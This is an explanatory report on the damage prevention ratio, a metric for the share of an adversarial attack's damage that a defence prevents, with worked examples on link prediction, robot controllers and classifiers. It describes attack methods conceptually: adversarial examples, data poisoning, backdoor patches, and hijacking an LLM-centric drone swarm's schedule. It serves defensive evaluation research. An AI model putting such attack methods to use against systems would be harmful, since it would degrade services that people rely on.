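# Measuring how much of an attack's damage a defence prevents

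## Attacks, defences and the losses the measure compares

The damage prevention ratio (DPR) measures the share of damage from an adversarial attack on a machine-learning system that a defence prevents. It is 0% if the defence makes no difference and 100% if the attacked system does as well as it did before the attack. *Adversarial Robustness of Similarity-Based Link Prediction* (Zhou, Michalak and Vorobeychik, 2019) introduced the ratio for programs that predict missing links in social networks. Researchers have since used it, often under the name "recovery", for robot control, fact-checking and other tasks. Calculating the ratio takes two subtractions and a division, but the hard part is choosing the numbers that go into it, or judging someone else's choice.

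### Attacks and budgets

An adversarial attack is a change to a system's input or training data that is meant to make the system fail. Snow on a road sign can also fool a camera, but it is not an attack because nobody chose where it landed. Because attackers look for changes that cause failure, attacks are far better than chance at finding rare failures. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails once in a billion random cases, where a million random tests would have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

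In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input to a system already in use. The altered input is called an adversarial example. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a guide to the field from the US standards agency NIST, describes a well-known case in which researchers fooled a road-sign classifier by putting black and white stickers on road signs. Attackers outside the laboratory often put in less effort. Among 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain, researchers found 100 adversarial examples, whose creators had used simple tricks such as cropping, masking or blurring an image.

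Poisoning happens earlier, during training. In one of the first cases, which Vassilev and colleagues also recount, attackers wrote "spam" emails full of long runs of words from ordinary correspondence and got them into a spam filter's training data. The filter learned to associate those words with spam and began to block legitimate mail. Backdoor attacks need access both during training and afterwards. The attacker adds a small patch to some training images and changes their labels, and the trained model then gives any image with that patch the label the attacker wanted.

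Every serious evaluation limits how much the attacker may change. This limit is called the attack budget. Without it, an attacker could turn a photograph of a stop sign into a photograph of a cat, and a classifier that answered "cat" would be correct. For images, the budget is usually a number ε (epsilon), the most the attacker may change any single pixel. A common value is 8/255, or eight steps on the 256-level scale of pixel brightness. Zhou and colleagues study an attacker who hides a relationship by deleting links from the observed network, so their budget is the number of links the attacker may delete, k_A. They reason that deleting a link has a drawback for the attacker, since people who communicate usually need to.

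A defence is any change to a system, or to the way it gets its data, that is meant to maintain performance under attack. The standard example is adversarial training, in which the developer generates adversarial examples while the model is training, labels them correctly and trains on them along with the ordinary data. Other defences leave the model unchanged and clean its input, for instance by compressing each camera image to try to remove the attacker's fine-grained changes. In the social-network setting, the analyst defends by checking a limited number of relationships so thoroughly that the attacker can no longer hide them.

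### Loss, accuracy and attack success rate

A loss is a number that measures how badly a system did on an input or over a run, with higher numbers being worse. The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and its average over many inputs is the error rate. Other losses are graded. They may be higher for a confident mistake than for a hesitant one, or for a long detour than for a short one. Developers train most models by minimising some loss, and an attacker who wants to do harm tries to increase a loss.

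Carlini and colleagues define robustness by the highest loss that any change within the budget can produce for each input, averaged over all inputs. Evaluators usually can't compute this average because there are too many possible changes to try, so they run an attack algorithm and record the loss it causes. The measured loss is therefore a lower bound on the worst case, and a better attack might raise it.

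Accuracy is the share of inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under attack, and it is hard to interpret without knowing which attack was used. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended image classifiers, lists a model called MeanSparse with 93.60% accuracy on clean images and 75.28% under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. A different attack lowers the same model's accuracy to 73.10%.

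Attack success rate (ASR) measures outcomes from the attacker's point of view. *A Survey of Adversarial Learning on Graph* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) defines it as the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attacks, within a fixed budget. The rate therefore depends on what counts as success. In *Defense-in-Depth at the Perception-Reasoning Interface of LLM-Centric Agentic UAV Swarms* (2026), the attacker tries to take over a drone swarm's schedule, and an attack succeeds in a time slot only if the swarm carries out the attacker's whole assignment. Attacks succeeded in 6.6% of slots with no defence and 0.1% with one. Partly diverting the swarm also harms its operator but doesn't add to the success rate, so the paper tracks cost separately. *DREAM* (2025), a test of AI agents, likewise pairs a count of successful malicious steps with a score for how severe the consequences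 were.

### The four measurements

A full evaluation runs the system four times, with and without the attack and with and without the defence. Each combination gives one loss.

| | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| **No defence** | L_0, the clean loss | L_A, the undefended attacked loss |
| **Defence in place** | L_D0, the defended clean loss | L_D, the defended attacked loss |

The damage prevention ratio uses three of them:

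DPR = (L_A − L_D) / (L_A − L_0)

The denominator, L_A − L_0, is the extra loss that the attack causes when there is no defence. We call this the attack-induced loss, or the damage for short. The numerator is the part of that loss that the defence prevents.

Take a robot that sorts parcels, and let the loss be the share of tasks it fails. With no attack it fails 20% of them, so L_0 = 0.20. An attacker tampers with its camera image and it fails every task, so L_A = 1.00. With a defence in place and the attack still running it fails 40%, so L_D = 0.40. The attack's damage is 1.00 − 0.20 = 0.80, and the defence prevents 1.00 − 0.40 = 0.60 of it:

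DPR = 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75, or 75%

Many papers on robots use a performance score, where higher is better. *ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of attacks on robot controllers, defines "defense recovery" as (defended score − attacked score) / (clean score − attacked score). The parcel robot's success rates are 80% clean, 0% attacked and 60% defended, so its defense recovery is (60 − 0) / (80 − 0), again 75%. Using failure rates instead of success rates flips the sign of both differences, which leaves the ratio unchanged.

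The following interpretations assume that the attack causes damage, meaning L_A is above L_0. A value of 0 means the defence has made no difference, since L_D equals L_A. A value of 1 means it has undone all the damage, and the attacked system is back at its clean loss. A negative value means the attacked system does worse with the defence than without it. The parcel robot can't show this, because it already fails every task under attack. But suppose a weaker attack makes it fail 60% of tasks, and a defence raises that to 70%. The ratio is then (0.60 − 0.70) / (0.60 − 0.20), or −25%. Zhang and colleagues observed a negative value with a defence that adds random noise to camera images, which can corrupt pixels the controller needs. Values above 1 are also possible, and mean that the defended system does better under attack than the undefended system does without an attack.

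The formula omits L_D0, the defended system's loss when nobody is attacking, and this is a real gap. Suppose the defended parcel robot fails 25% of its tasks without an attack. The defence then raises the failure rate in unattacked runs by L_D0 − L_0 = 0.05. It lowers the rate in attacked runs by 0.60, so it reduces total failures only if more than about one run in thirteen is attacked, yet the ratio is 75% however often attacks occur.

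Losses of clean accuracy this large are common. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 adversarially trained image classifiers from RobustBench with ordinary models of the same or a similar architecture. The average loss ranged from 3.5 percentage points on the mildest of four benchmark settings to 17.5 on the harshest. Bunzel criticises papers on robust models for almost never giving the ordinary model's accuracy. In this report's notation, they give L_D0 and L_D (0.064 and 0.247 for MeanSparse under AutoAttack), but readers also need L_0 and L_A to work out how much damage the defence prevented.

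### Why ask for a share as well as a level

Performance under attack is what users experience, but it combines the damage done by the attack with errors the system would have made anyway. A system that fails 40% of the time under attack may have failed 20% or 35% of the time without it. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Relational Reasoning in LVLMs* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, rejects raw defended accuracy as a measure because defended models start from different clean accuracies. Calculating the share of the attack's damage that each defence prevents puts them on a common scale.

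*RECLAIM* (2026), a defence for robots against adversarial patches (printed patterns that disrupt a robot's vision), reports success rates with and without an attack. Under attack, the robot completed none of its tasks undefended and 52.92% with the defence. With no attack and no defence, it averaged only 68.75% across the four task suites, so the defence recovered 52.92 / 68.75, or 76.97%, of the success lost to the attack. A rival defence recovered 59.39%. With no attack, the defence lowered average success by only 1.25 percentage points, but success fell from 50% to 30% on the suite with the longest tasks and rose from 75% to 80% on the other three. A buyer who needs a robot for long tasks would therefore want to see the results for each suite as well as the overall recovery.

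### What an evaluator has to decide

The loss has to be defined first, because everything else is calculated from differences between losses. If the loss is the number of failed tasks, a robot that drops a parcel counts the same as one that drives into a colleague. If the collision matters more, the loss has to give it more weight, and the same runs may then give a quite different ratio.

The attack and its budget come next. It matters most whether the attacker built the attack against the undefended system and replayed it unchanged (a fixed attack) or optimised it with the defence in place (an adaptive attack). Carlini and colleagues consider tests without adaptive attacks to be "of very limited utility". A fixed attack may fail only because it was built for a different system, which makes L_D too low and the ratio too high. Zhang and colleagues found this pattern with image compression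 and median filtering, a way of smoothing an image. Against fixed attacks, these two had the best recovery scores of the defences tested, but they lost more than added noise did once the attacker took the defence into account.

The damage prevention ratio divides by the attack-induced loss, whereas the study of image-question models divides the accuracy still missing under attack by the clean accuracy. Subtracting the study's figure from 1 gives the damage prevention ratio only if the attack would have reduced the undefended model's accuracy to zero.

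The last decision is how to average. Zhou and colleagues added up the losses from 2,000 simulated attacks and then divided once. Zhang and colleagues computed a ratio for each setting and then averaged the ratios, which gives a task that the attack barely affected the same weight as one that it ruined.

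## How the damage prevention ratio was first defined and used

Zhou and colleagues devised the ratio with criminal investigations in mind. An analyst wants to know who in a network knows whom. She queries one pair of people at a time, through interviews or phone records, and each query returns either "edge" (the two are in contact) or "non-edge". Because queries cost money, she leaves many pairs unqueried and guesses those from the answers she has. Someone in the network wants her to guess wrong about one particular pair, and he can intimidate witnesses into denying relationships that exist.

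She assumes that people with many contacts in common probably know each other. She gives each unasked pair a similarity score, written Sim, and predicts a link if the score reaches a threshold θ (theta). The simplest score is the number of common neighbours, or people linked to both. Other scores adjust this count for how many links people have. The Sørensen score doubles the count and divides it by the two people's total number of links, so three shared contacts count for less when the pair has many links. Resource allocation gives less weight to a shared contact who has many links.

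### Who moves first

The analyst's tamper-proof checks are her "reliable" queries. Each takes extra work, such as several interviews or a background check, so she can afford only k_D of them. What follows is a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move and the other sees it before replying:

1. The analyst chooses which queries to make reliable.
2. The attacker sees her choice and deletes up to k_A links from the answers to her other queries, to make the similarity of his target pair as low as possible.
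3. The analyst computes similarity scores from the links that remain and makes her predictions.

The attacker knows the true network and which pairs the defender wants to predict. The defender doesn't know the network or which link the attacker wants to hide, so she must plan with probabilities, which makes the game Bayesian. The attacker is adaptive because he moves second, so he never tries to delete a link she has protected.

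If the score is the number of common neighbours, the attacker can remove a common neighbour equally well by deleting either of that person's two links to the target pair. Zhou and colleagues assume that he deletes the one that does the analyst less harm. This is a standard convention in such games (the "strong Stackelberg equilibrium"), but a real criminal has no reason to follow it.

The convention also makes the attacker's choice hard to compute. Suppose none of the pairs on the analyst's list are really linked, and everyone in them is a common neighbour of the target pair. If the attacker cuts two of these people off from the same member of the target pair, they still share the other member as a neighbour. If he cuts them off from different members, they share no neighbours, and the analyst is less likely to predict a link that isn't there. To do her the least harm, he therefore has to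 split the people into two groups so that as many of her pairs as possible have one person in each group. This is the maximum cut problem, and no known algorithm solves it quickly for every large network.

### A worked example

The experiments use an exponential loss for each pair the analyst predicts:

loss = exp(−yβ(Sim − θ))

Here y is 1 if the pair really has a link and −1 if it doesn't. β (beta) sets how fast the loss changes with the score. For a true link, the loss shrinks as the similarity rises above the threshold and grows as the similarity falls below it.

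Suppose β = 1 and θ = 2 for one true link. The two people have three common neighbours, and the attacker can tamper with the evidence about two of them but not the third, whose contacts are on public record. With no defence, he removes both and the similarity falls from 3 to 1. If the analyst protects one of these two neighbours, which takes two reliable queries, one for each of that neighbour's links to the pair, the attacker can remove only the other and the similarity falls to 2.

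| | Similarity | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| No attack (L_0) | 3 | exp(−1) = 0.368 |
| Attack, no defence (L_A) | 1 | exp(1) = 2.718 |
| Attack, one neighbour protected (L_D) | 2 | exp(0) = 1 |

DPR = (2.718 − 1) / (2.718 − 0.368) = 1.718 / 2.350 = 0.73, or 73%

The defence stopped half of the deletions but prevented 73% of the damage, because the second deletion does more damage than the first. Losing one neighbour raises the analyst's loss by 0.632, and losing a second raises it by another 1.718. Stopping either deletion prevents the larger increase. If she had counted only wrong predictions, the damage prevention ratio would have been 100%, since a similarity of 2 still reaches the threshold and she still predicts the link.

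If the defender makes only one of the neighbour's two queries reliable, the attacker deletes the other link. The similarity then falls to 1 and the ratio is 0, so the partial protection prevents none of the damage.

### Why an attack can help the analyst

The attacker cares about one score and the analyst cares about a whole list of them, so the game is not zero-sum, and one player's gain is not always the other's loss. Some pairs on the analyst's list wrongly look similar even though they have no link, and deleting links can correct those mistakes by accident.

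Suppose her list has a second pair, one of the two criminals and a shopkeeper he has never met. They also have three common neighbours, so her loss on this pair is exp(3 − 2) = 2.718. The attacker deletes one link, between this criminal and someone who is a common neighbour in both pairs. Both similarities fall from 3 to 2. Her loss on the true link rises from 0.368 to 1, but her loss on the second pair falls from 2.718 to 1. The attack therefore helps her, lowering her total loss from 3.086 to 2.

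This can also happen in another way with scores that correct for popularity. Deleting one of a person's links lowers their total, which can raise their Sørensen score with everybody else, including people they really know.

This also explains how the ratio can exceed 1. An analyst who plans well protects the links whose deletion would raise her loss and leaves open those whose deletion would lower it, so the attacker may bring her loss below L_0. But if the undefended attack already lowers her loss, the denominator L_A − L_0 is negative and the ratio no longer has its usual meaning.

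### Choosing which links to protect

The exact game is too hard to solve, so Zhou and colleagues assume that each deletion does a fixed amount of damage, whatever else the attacker deletes. This is far from true in the worked example, where the second deletion does nearly three times as much damage as the first. But the assumption makes planning possible, and the experiments show whether the resulting plans are any good.

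Both defences start from a large set of samples, each consisting of one possible network and one link that the attacker might want to hide. For every common neighbour in a sample, they calculate the damage from deleting each of the two links. Suppose the damage is 1 for one link and 3 for the other. If the analyst protects neither, the attacker deletes the first link and the damage is 1. Protecting only the second link changes nothing. Protecting only the first raises the damage to 3, because the attacker deletes the second instead. The damage falls to 0 only if the analyst protects both.

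IDOpt (Independent Damage Optimization) sums these costs over the samples and searches for the set of k_D reliable queries that makes the total smallest. This is an integer program, an optimisation problem with yes-or-no variables, and it becomes slow with many samples or a large network. IDRank (Independent Damage Ranking) is a shortcut that takes the smaller of the two damages for each common neighbour and, if it is positive, adds it to the scores of both links. The analyst then protects the k_D links with the highest total scores.

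The baseline is PPN (Protect Potential Neighbors), which picks reliable queries at random from those between the people on the analyst's list and everyone else.

### How much damage there was to prevent

The experiments used graphs of 500 nodes from four sources. Two were artificial. PA came from a model in which new nodes tend to link to nodes that already have many links. PLD had a preset distribution of links per node, and averaged about half as many as PA. The other two were samples from networks of Facebook pages, one of television shows (TVShow) and one of government pages (Gov).

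Before testing any defence, Zhou and colleagues measured how much harm the attack did. The analyst was interested in people who were either well connected or drawn from the whole network. The attacker hid a link between two of those people (a targeted attack) or between two people drawn at random. The table gives the percentage change in the analyst's total loss over 1,000 simulated attacks.

| Network and score | Targeted, well connected | Random, well connected | Targeted, whole network | Random, whole network |
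|---|---|---|---|---|
| TVShow, common neighbours | +23.524 | +1.400 | +3.196 | +0.022 |
| TVShow, Sørensen | +11.274 | +0.589 | +1.424 | −0.002 |
| TVShow, resource allocation | +9.461 | +0.101 | +3.371 | +0.005 |
| TVShow, Salton | +22.632 | +0.727 | +7.695 | −0.025 |
| PA, common neighbours | +7.167 | +1.072 | +0.394 | +0.138 |
| PA, Sørensen | +5.292 | +0.589 | −0.302 | +0.061 |
| PA, resource allocation | +17.628 | +2.408 | +0.952 | −0.046 |
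| PA, Salton | +8.911 | +1.659 | +1.673 | +0.3945 |

(Salton is another score that corrects for popularity.) In four of the 32 cases, the attack lowered the analyst's loss. Three of these falls are tiny, and the largest is 0.3%. But each figure is a total over 1,000 attacks, so individual attacks that lowered her loss could be fairly common even where the total loss rose.

For every network and score, the damage was greatest in the first column, with rises of between 5% and 24%, and the study tested its defences in this situation. This was sensible, because an attack that raises the loss by 0.02% is hardly worth defending against, and a ratio with such a small denominator would be mostly noise. But it means that the published ratios describe the analyst's most vulnerable case.

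### What the defences prevented

In the main experiment, the analyst had to predict which of ten well-connected people were linked to each other. About half of the 45 pairs were. She could make reliable any of roughly 5,000 queries, one for nearly every pairing of one of these ten people with someone else in the network. IDOpt and IDRank used 4,000 samples for planning. The attacker could make one deletion for every common neighbour of his target pair, enough to reduce an unprotected pair's count to zero.

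On the PA graphs, with common neighbours as the score, 100 reliable queries (about 2% of the total) prevented almost 60% of the damage, and 500 queries (about 10%) prevented around 80%. The first 100 queries prevented an average of about 0.6 percentage points of the damage each, and the next 400 about 0.05 each. Returns also diminished on the other networks, most clearly on PLD. The shortcut, IDRank, did nearly as well as IDOpt in most cases.

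PPN had almost no effect even with 20% of the queries, ten times as many as the planned defences needed to prevent most of the damage. The rule about protecting both links largely explains this. If an analyst protects a random fifth of the links, the chance that she covers both links of a given common neighbour is only 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. Far more often she covers just one, which either does nothing or pushes the attacker towards the more harmful link. Zhou and colleagues found that adding random reliable queries sometimes left the analyst worse off.

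The ratios are less impressive given the size of the damage. In the table, the attack on PA graphs with common neighbours raised the loss by about 7.2%. If the damage was similar in the main experiment, preventing 60% of it left the loss about 2.9% above its clean level, and preventing 80% left it about 1.4% above. These are good results, but a reader who saw only "80%" might greatly overestimate how much the defence lowered the loss.

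Two other attacks tested the assumption that the attacker breaks ties in the analyst's favour. UnbiasedDel deletes either of a common neighbour's two links without regard to the harm to the analyst, and RandDel deletes each unprotected link with a probability of one half. Both planned defences also limited the damage from these attacks on the PA and TVShow graphs, although neither was designed for them.

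The set-up also explains why the formula omits L_D0, the defended clean loss. Without tampering, ordinary and reliable queries both return the truth, so the analyst sees the same network either way and L_D0 equals L_0. Making queries reliable does take effort, which the study shows by plotting the ratio against the number of reliable queries. Defences that retrain a model or alter its input usually do raise the clean loss.

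### The ratio in later work on graphs

Two surveys of attacks on graph data introduced the formula to people outside link prediction. Chen and colleagues restated it in general terms in 2020, defining L_D as the defender's loss "with a certain defense strategy". This definition doesn't mention reliable queries, so the ratio can apply to any defence. Without those queries, the original reason for ignoring the harm a defence does on clean data no longer applies.

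*Adversarial Attack and Defense on Graph Data* (2018) was first published before the damage prevention ratio existed. Sun, Dou and colleagues added the ratio in a later revision, keeping the original wording about reliable queries and listing it among the "unique" metrics, those that particular papers had used. In their table of about thirty defence papers, only the link-prediction study appears with the ratio, while more than half of the papers report some form of accuracy. The table in Chen and colleagues also has a single entry for the ratio.

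The ratio was one of many competing metrics. Both surveys list "robustness merit", for example, but define it differently. Sun and colleagues subtract the ordinary model's accuracy under attack from the defended model's. With error rate as the loss, this is L_A − L_D, the numerator of the damage prevention ratio. Chen and colleagues subtract accuracy before the attack from accuracy after it. They end their survey by asking how to choose among so many metrics.

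Later graph studies have continued to use other measures. In *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026) ran more than 453,000 experiments on graph neural networks, which classify each node of a network using its neighbours. They scored seven attacks and eight defences by misclassification rate, the share of targeted nodes that a model gets wrong.

A reader can work out a rough ratio from the benchmark's results. On Cora, a network of scientific papers linked by citations, an attack called Nettack, limited to one change per target, fooled an ordinary model on 29.60% of targets and a defended model, GNNGuard, on 6.80%. Each model had classified all of its targets correctly before the attack, so the clean loss is zero by construction and the ratio is (29.60 − 6.80) / 29.60, or 77%. This ratio is rough because the benchmark picks targets separately for each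 model. GNNGuard was tested only on nodes it had already classified correctly, so any mistakes it makes without an attack don't count against it.

Ngo and colleagues also found that well-connected nodes are harder to attack, whereas the attacker in the link-prediction study did the most damage by targeting well-connected people. The attackers' budgets may explain some of the difference. A single change has little effect on a node with a hundred neighbours, but the link-prediction attacker was allowed an extra deletion for every common neighbour, and well-connected people have more of these.

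*Spear and Shield* (2023), which studies link prediction in networks that change over time, is closer to the original problem. It reports how often the true link ranks among a model's top ten guesses, and how much each attack lowers performance on average. In one test, the strongest attack lowered performance by 13.3% on average, and random changes by 10.1%. On a network of Bitcoin traders, the attacks did little harm and the defences raised performance by only 1.9% on average. The paper attributes this small gain to the small gap between the clean and attacked networks. That explanation is sensible, but a reader needs to know the size of the gap to tell whether 1.9% is most of the lost performance or very little of it.

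## Choosing the loss to measure

In the link-prediction example, protecting one neighbour prevented 73% of the damage when measured by the exponential loss and 100% when measured by the number of wrong predictions, even though the attack, the defence and the predictions were the same. The gap can be much larger, since a defence that corrects no mistakes can score above 80% on one common loss and 0% on another.

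### Changes that matter and changes that don't

Changing the units of a loss has no effect on the ratio. Suppose an evaluator replaces each loss L with aL + b, where a is any number above 0. The ratio becomes

((aL_A + b) − (aL_D + b)) / ((aL_A + b) − (aL_0 + b)) = a(L_A − L_D) / a(L_A − L_0)

The b cancels in each subtraction and the a cancels in the division, so the DPR doesn't change. An evaluator can measure failures as a fraction or a percentage, or costs in dollars or euros, as long as all three losses use the same units.

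The same algebra gives the version for accuracy. With 0–1 error (1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right one), the average loss is 1 − Acc, where Acc is the accuracy. The 1s cancel, and

DPR = (Acc_D − Acc_A) / (Acc_0 − Acc_A)

Nonlinear transformations of the loss do change the ratio. If L_0 = 1, L_A = 9 and L_D = 4, the DPR is 5/8, or 62.5%. Taking the square root of each loss gives 1, 3 and 2, which lowers the DPR to 50%. Changing β in the exponential loss also changes the ratio. In the link-prediction example, setting β to 2 instead of 1 raises the ratio from 73% to 88%, and setting it to 0.1 lowers it to 52%. A ratio based on this loss therefore means little unless the reader knows β.

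### Losses for classifiers

Most classifiers give each class a score, called a logit, and then convert the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. The class with the highest logit is the model's answer.

0–1 error depends only on whether the model's top answer is correct. It suits a system that acts on that answer regardless of the model's confidence, and it always lies between 0 and 1. An attack that cuts the true class's probability from 0.99 to 0.51 in a two-class problem does no damage by this measure.

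0–1 error is also hard to attack directly, because most tiny changes to an input don't change the error, so the attacker has no direction to follow. Attack algorithms therefore increase a smoother loss, and the evaluator counts the resulting mistakes. The choice of loss affects the count. In *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (2026), Al-Najjar and Jelasity attacked a defended image classifier that classified 72.58% of clean images correctly. Its robust accuracy was 44.06% when the attack maximised cross-entropy and 39.59% when it maximised a loss based on differences between logits.

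Cross-entropy is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the true class. It is 0.105 at p = 0.9, 0.693 at p = 0.5 and 4.605 at p = 0.01, and it has no upper limit. Expected cross-entropy is lowest when the model's probabilities are accurate. For example, a model that will be right 70% of the time gets the lowest expected loss by giving its answer a probability of 70%. Cross-entropy is therefore a natural choice when somebody uses the probabilities, for instance to decide which cases a person should check.

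The margin loss is the highest logit among the wrong classes minus the logit of the true class. It is negative for right answers and positive for wrong ones, and has no upper or lower limit. Yu, Qin and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting and Evaluating Neural Network Robustness*, plotted the margin instead of cross-entropy because the model changes its answer where the margin crosses zero. When there are more than two classes, no single value of cross-entropy marks that change.

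Hinge loss is the margin loss plus 1, with negative values replaced by 0. It is 0 when the true class leads by at least one point, so a bigger lead doesn't reduce it further. It has no upper limit.

### A defence that changes no predictions

In a two-class example with four inputs, the undefended model gives the true class a probability of 0.9 on each input when it is clean and 0.01 when it is attacked. The average cross-entropy is 0.105 without the attack and 4.605 with it.

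Defence A restores two of the four inputs completely and does nothing for the other two. Its average cross-entropy under attack is 2.355, so the DPR is (4.605 − 2.355) / (4.605 − 0.105), or 50%. The DPR is also 50% when measured with 0–1 error, because the defence removes two of the four mistakes.

Defence B divides all the model's logits by 10. On attacked inputs, the true class's logit goes from 4.595 below the other class's to 0.460 below. The model still gives the wrong answer every time, but the true class's probability rises from 0.01 to 0.387 and cross-entropy falls from 4.605 to 0.949. The DPR is (4.605 − 0.949) / (4.605 − 0.105), or 81%.

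Defence A scores 50% on every loss in the table below, because it either fully repairs an input or leaves it untouched. Defence B's score depends on the loss.

| Loss | Clean (L_0) | Attacked (L_A) | Attacked, defence B (L_D) | DPR of defence B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 error | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| 1 − p | 0.100 | 0.990 | 0.613 | 42% |
| Margin loss | −2.197 | 4.595 | 0.460 | 61% |
| (1 − p)² | 0.010 | 0.980 | 0.376 | 62% |
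| Hinge loss | 0 | 5.595 | 1.460 | 74% |
| Cross-entropy | 0.105 | 4.605 | 0.949 | 81% |

Using a bounded loss does not prevent this problem, because two of the losses that give defence B credit, 1 − p and (1 − p)², never exceed 1.

Defence B lowers the true class's probability on clean inputs from 0.9 to 0.555 and raises cross-entropy from 0.105 to 0.589, but the ratio leaves this out. Dividing the logits by ever larger numbers pushes both the clean and the attacked loss towards 0.693, the loss of a model that gives both classes a probability of one half whatever the input. Such a model is useless, but it still has a DPR of 87% by cross-entropy.

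### Calibrating before comparing

Dividing logits by a constant is called temperature scaling, and the constant is the temperature. It is normally used to calibrate a model, which means making its confidence match how often it is right. The developer picks the temperature that gives the lowest cross-entropy on held-out clean inputs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) calls temperature scaling the simplest and most effective way to calibrate a trained model, and notes that it can't reduce accuracy because the top answer stays the same.

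Calibration alone can change cross-entropy a lot. In *Sample Margin-Aware Recalibration of Temperature Scaling* (2025), a refined version of temperature scaling cut one image classifier's clean cross-entropy from 0.412 to 0.197. If a defended model is better calibrated than the undefended one, some of its apparent protection may come from calibration, and recalibrating the undefended model could have given the same benefit.

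The remedy is to calibrate both systems on the same clean data before measuring anything. Suppose that, over a large set of clean inputs, the undefended model is right 90% of the time when it is 90% confident, so it needs no adjustment. Defence B is right just as often but only 55.5% confident, so calibration multiplies its logits by 10. This restores the original model, and the DPR falls from 81% to 0%.

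The temperature must be fitted on clean data. The undefended model is wrong on all four attacked inputs, so the best temperature for those inputs is infinite. Calibrating on them would cut L_A from 4.605 to 0.693, which would remove most of the measured damage before any defence was applied.

Calibration doesn't lower the DPR of a defence that reduces confidence only under attack. If a defence left confidence at 0.9 on clean inputs and reduced it to 0.387 on attacked ones, the DPR by cross-entropy would still be 81% after calibration. I'd count that as protection only if a person reviews the model's uncertain answers.

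Another remedy is a loss that is unaffected by the scale of the logits. Al-Najjar and Jelasity's second attack used one, the difference of logits ratio, which divides the margin loss by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits and so needs at least three classes. Dividing every logit by 10 shrinks the margin loss and the gap equally, so defence B would score 0%. Yu and colleagues got a similar effect by dividing each model's logits by their largest absolute value. A third approach is to tune the temperature. The temperature in the GREAT Score, a robustness score, was originally chosen to make its ranking of models match rankings from real attacks as closely as possible. *GF-Score* (2026) sets the temperature from the models' clean accuracies instead, which avoids running attacks but relies on accurate models also being robust.

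Temperature can also inflate the ratio when it is calculated from accuracy. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) tested a language model that classified film reviews, using an attack that replaces words. The model was right on 88.96% of clean reviews and 17.82% of attacked ones. They then scaled up its logits until it was almost 100% confident in every answer. This changed none of its predictions, but accuracy under attack rose to 54.35%, because the attack relies on changes in the probabilities after each replacement, and the probabilities now hardly changed. The DPR calculated from 0–1 error is therefore 51%.

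The protection disappeared when the attacker calibrated a copy of the model, found adversarial examples on the copy and used them on the original. Accuracy fell back to 17.82%, for a DPR of 0%. Raina and colleagues found the same effect with an adversarial training method that had accidentally made a model overconfident. The model's accuracy under attack fell from 56.54% to 18.36% when the attacker used calibration. They recommend temperature scaling in every robustness evaluation.

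### When loss and accuracy rank models differently

Defence B is an artificial case, but the ranking of ordinary models can also change with the loss. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (Le, Dao and colleagues, 2025) proves that the only losses that always rank models in the same order as robust accuracy are 0–1 error multiplied by a positive constant, plus an offset. The offset may depend on the true class but not on the model's output.

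With ten classes, a model can be right while giving the true class a probability of just over 10%, if every other class gets just under 10%. Its cross-entropy is then almost ln 10, or 2.303. It can also be wrong while giving the true class just under 50%, with a cross-entropy of only about 0.693. A model that is barely right on every attacked input therefore has over three times the loss of a model that is barely wrong on every one. To rule this out, a loss has to give the same value to all right answers for a given class, and the same value to all wrong answers. Cross-entropy, margin and hinge losses don't do this.

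The theorem shows that reversals are possible, but not that they are common. Le and colleagues looked for them among trained models by comparing one classifier of small photographs with eight others. One of the eight had both higher accuracy and higher cross-entropy under attack than the first model, for all three types of attack budget they tried. They also found individual photographs on which the model with the lower cross-entropy was wrong and the other was right, but they had picked those photographs to illustrate the theorem.

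*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) reports a larger disagreement between loss and robust accuracy, but part of it arises because the two were measured at different attack budgets. The paper compares two models trained to classify pictures of clothes, one against attacks with a budget of 0.1 and the other against attacks with a budget of 0.2 (on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1). Under attacks with a budget of 0.1, their average cross-entropies were close, at 0.388 and 0.440. Their robust accuracies were 8.35% and 68.24% at a budget of 0.2, but 72.98% and 75.26% at 0.1. If the losses are listed in the same order as the accuracies, the model with the higher loss was still more accurate at 0.1, but only by about two percentage points.

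A much bigger reversal appears in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025), which tested defences for a classifier of handwritten digits. The paper reports both accuracy and cross-entropy, so a reader can calculate the DPR from either. Without a defence, the attack cut accuracy from 96% to 6% and raised cross-entropy from 0.12 to 16.33. The table shows four of the defences. MIX trains the model on a variety of randomised attacks. The two "Pure" defences leave training unchanged and use the training images to estimate what an attacked image looked like before the attack. AT is conventional adversarial training against a simple one-step attack.

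| Defence | Accuracy under attack | DPR by 0–1 error | Cross-entropy under attack | DPR by cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| onPure | 81% | 83% | 4.10 | 75% |
| offPure | 77% | 79% | 10.71 | 35% |
| MIX | 70% | 71% | 2.88 | 83% |
| AT | 14% | 9% | 14.90 | 9% |

Measured by 0–1 error, onPure is the best of these defences and MIX is third. Measured by cross-entropy, MIX is the best and offPure's score falls from 79% to 35%. Most of offPure's cross-entropy is not due to the attack, since it was already 10.18 on clean images. Under this attack, onPure is the better choice for somebody who only needs the digits read correctly, and MIX is better for somebody who relies on the probabilities. MIX also kept its accuracy on clean images at 97%, compared with 89% for onPure.

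### When a few inputs decide the result

offPure's clean loss looks strange beside its clean accuracy of 87%. A right answer among ten classes costs at most 2.303, so the 13% of images it got wrong must have cost more than 60 each on average. A loss of 60 means that the model gave the true class a probability of about one in 10²⁶.

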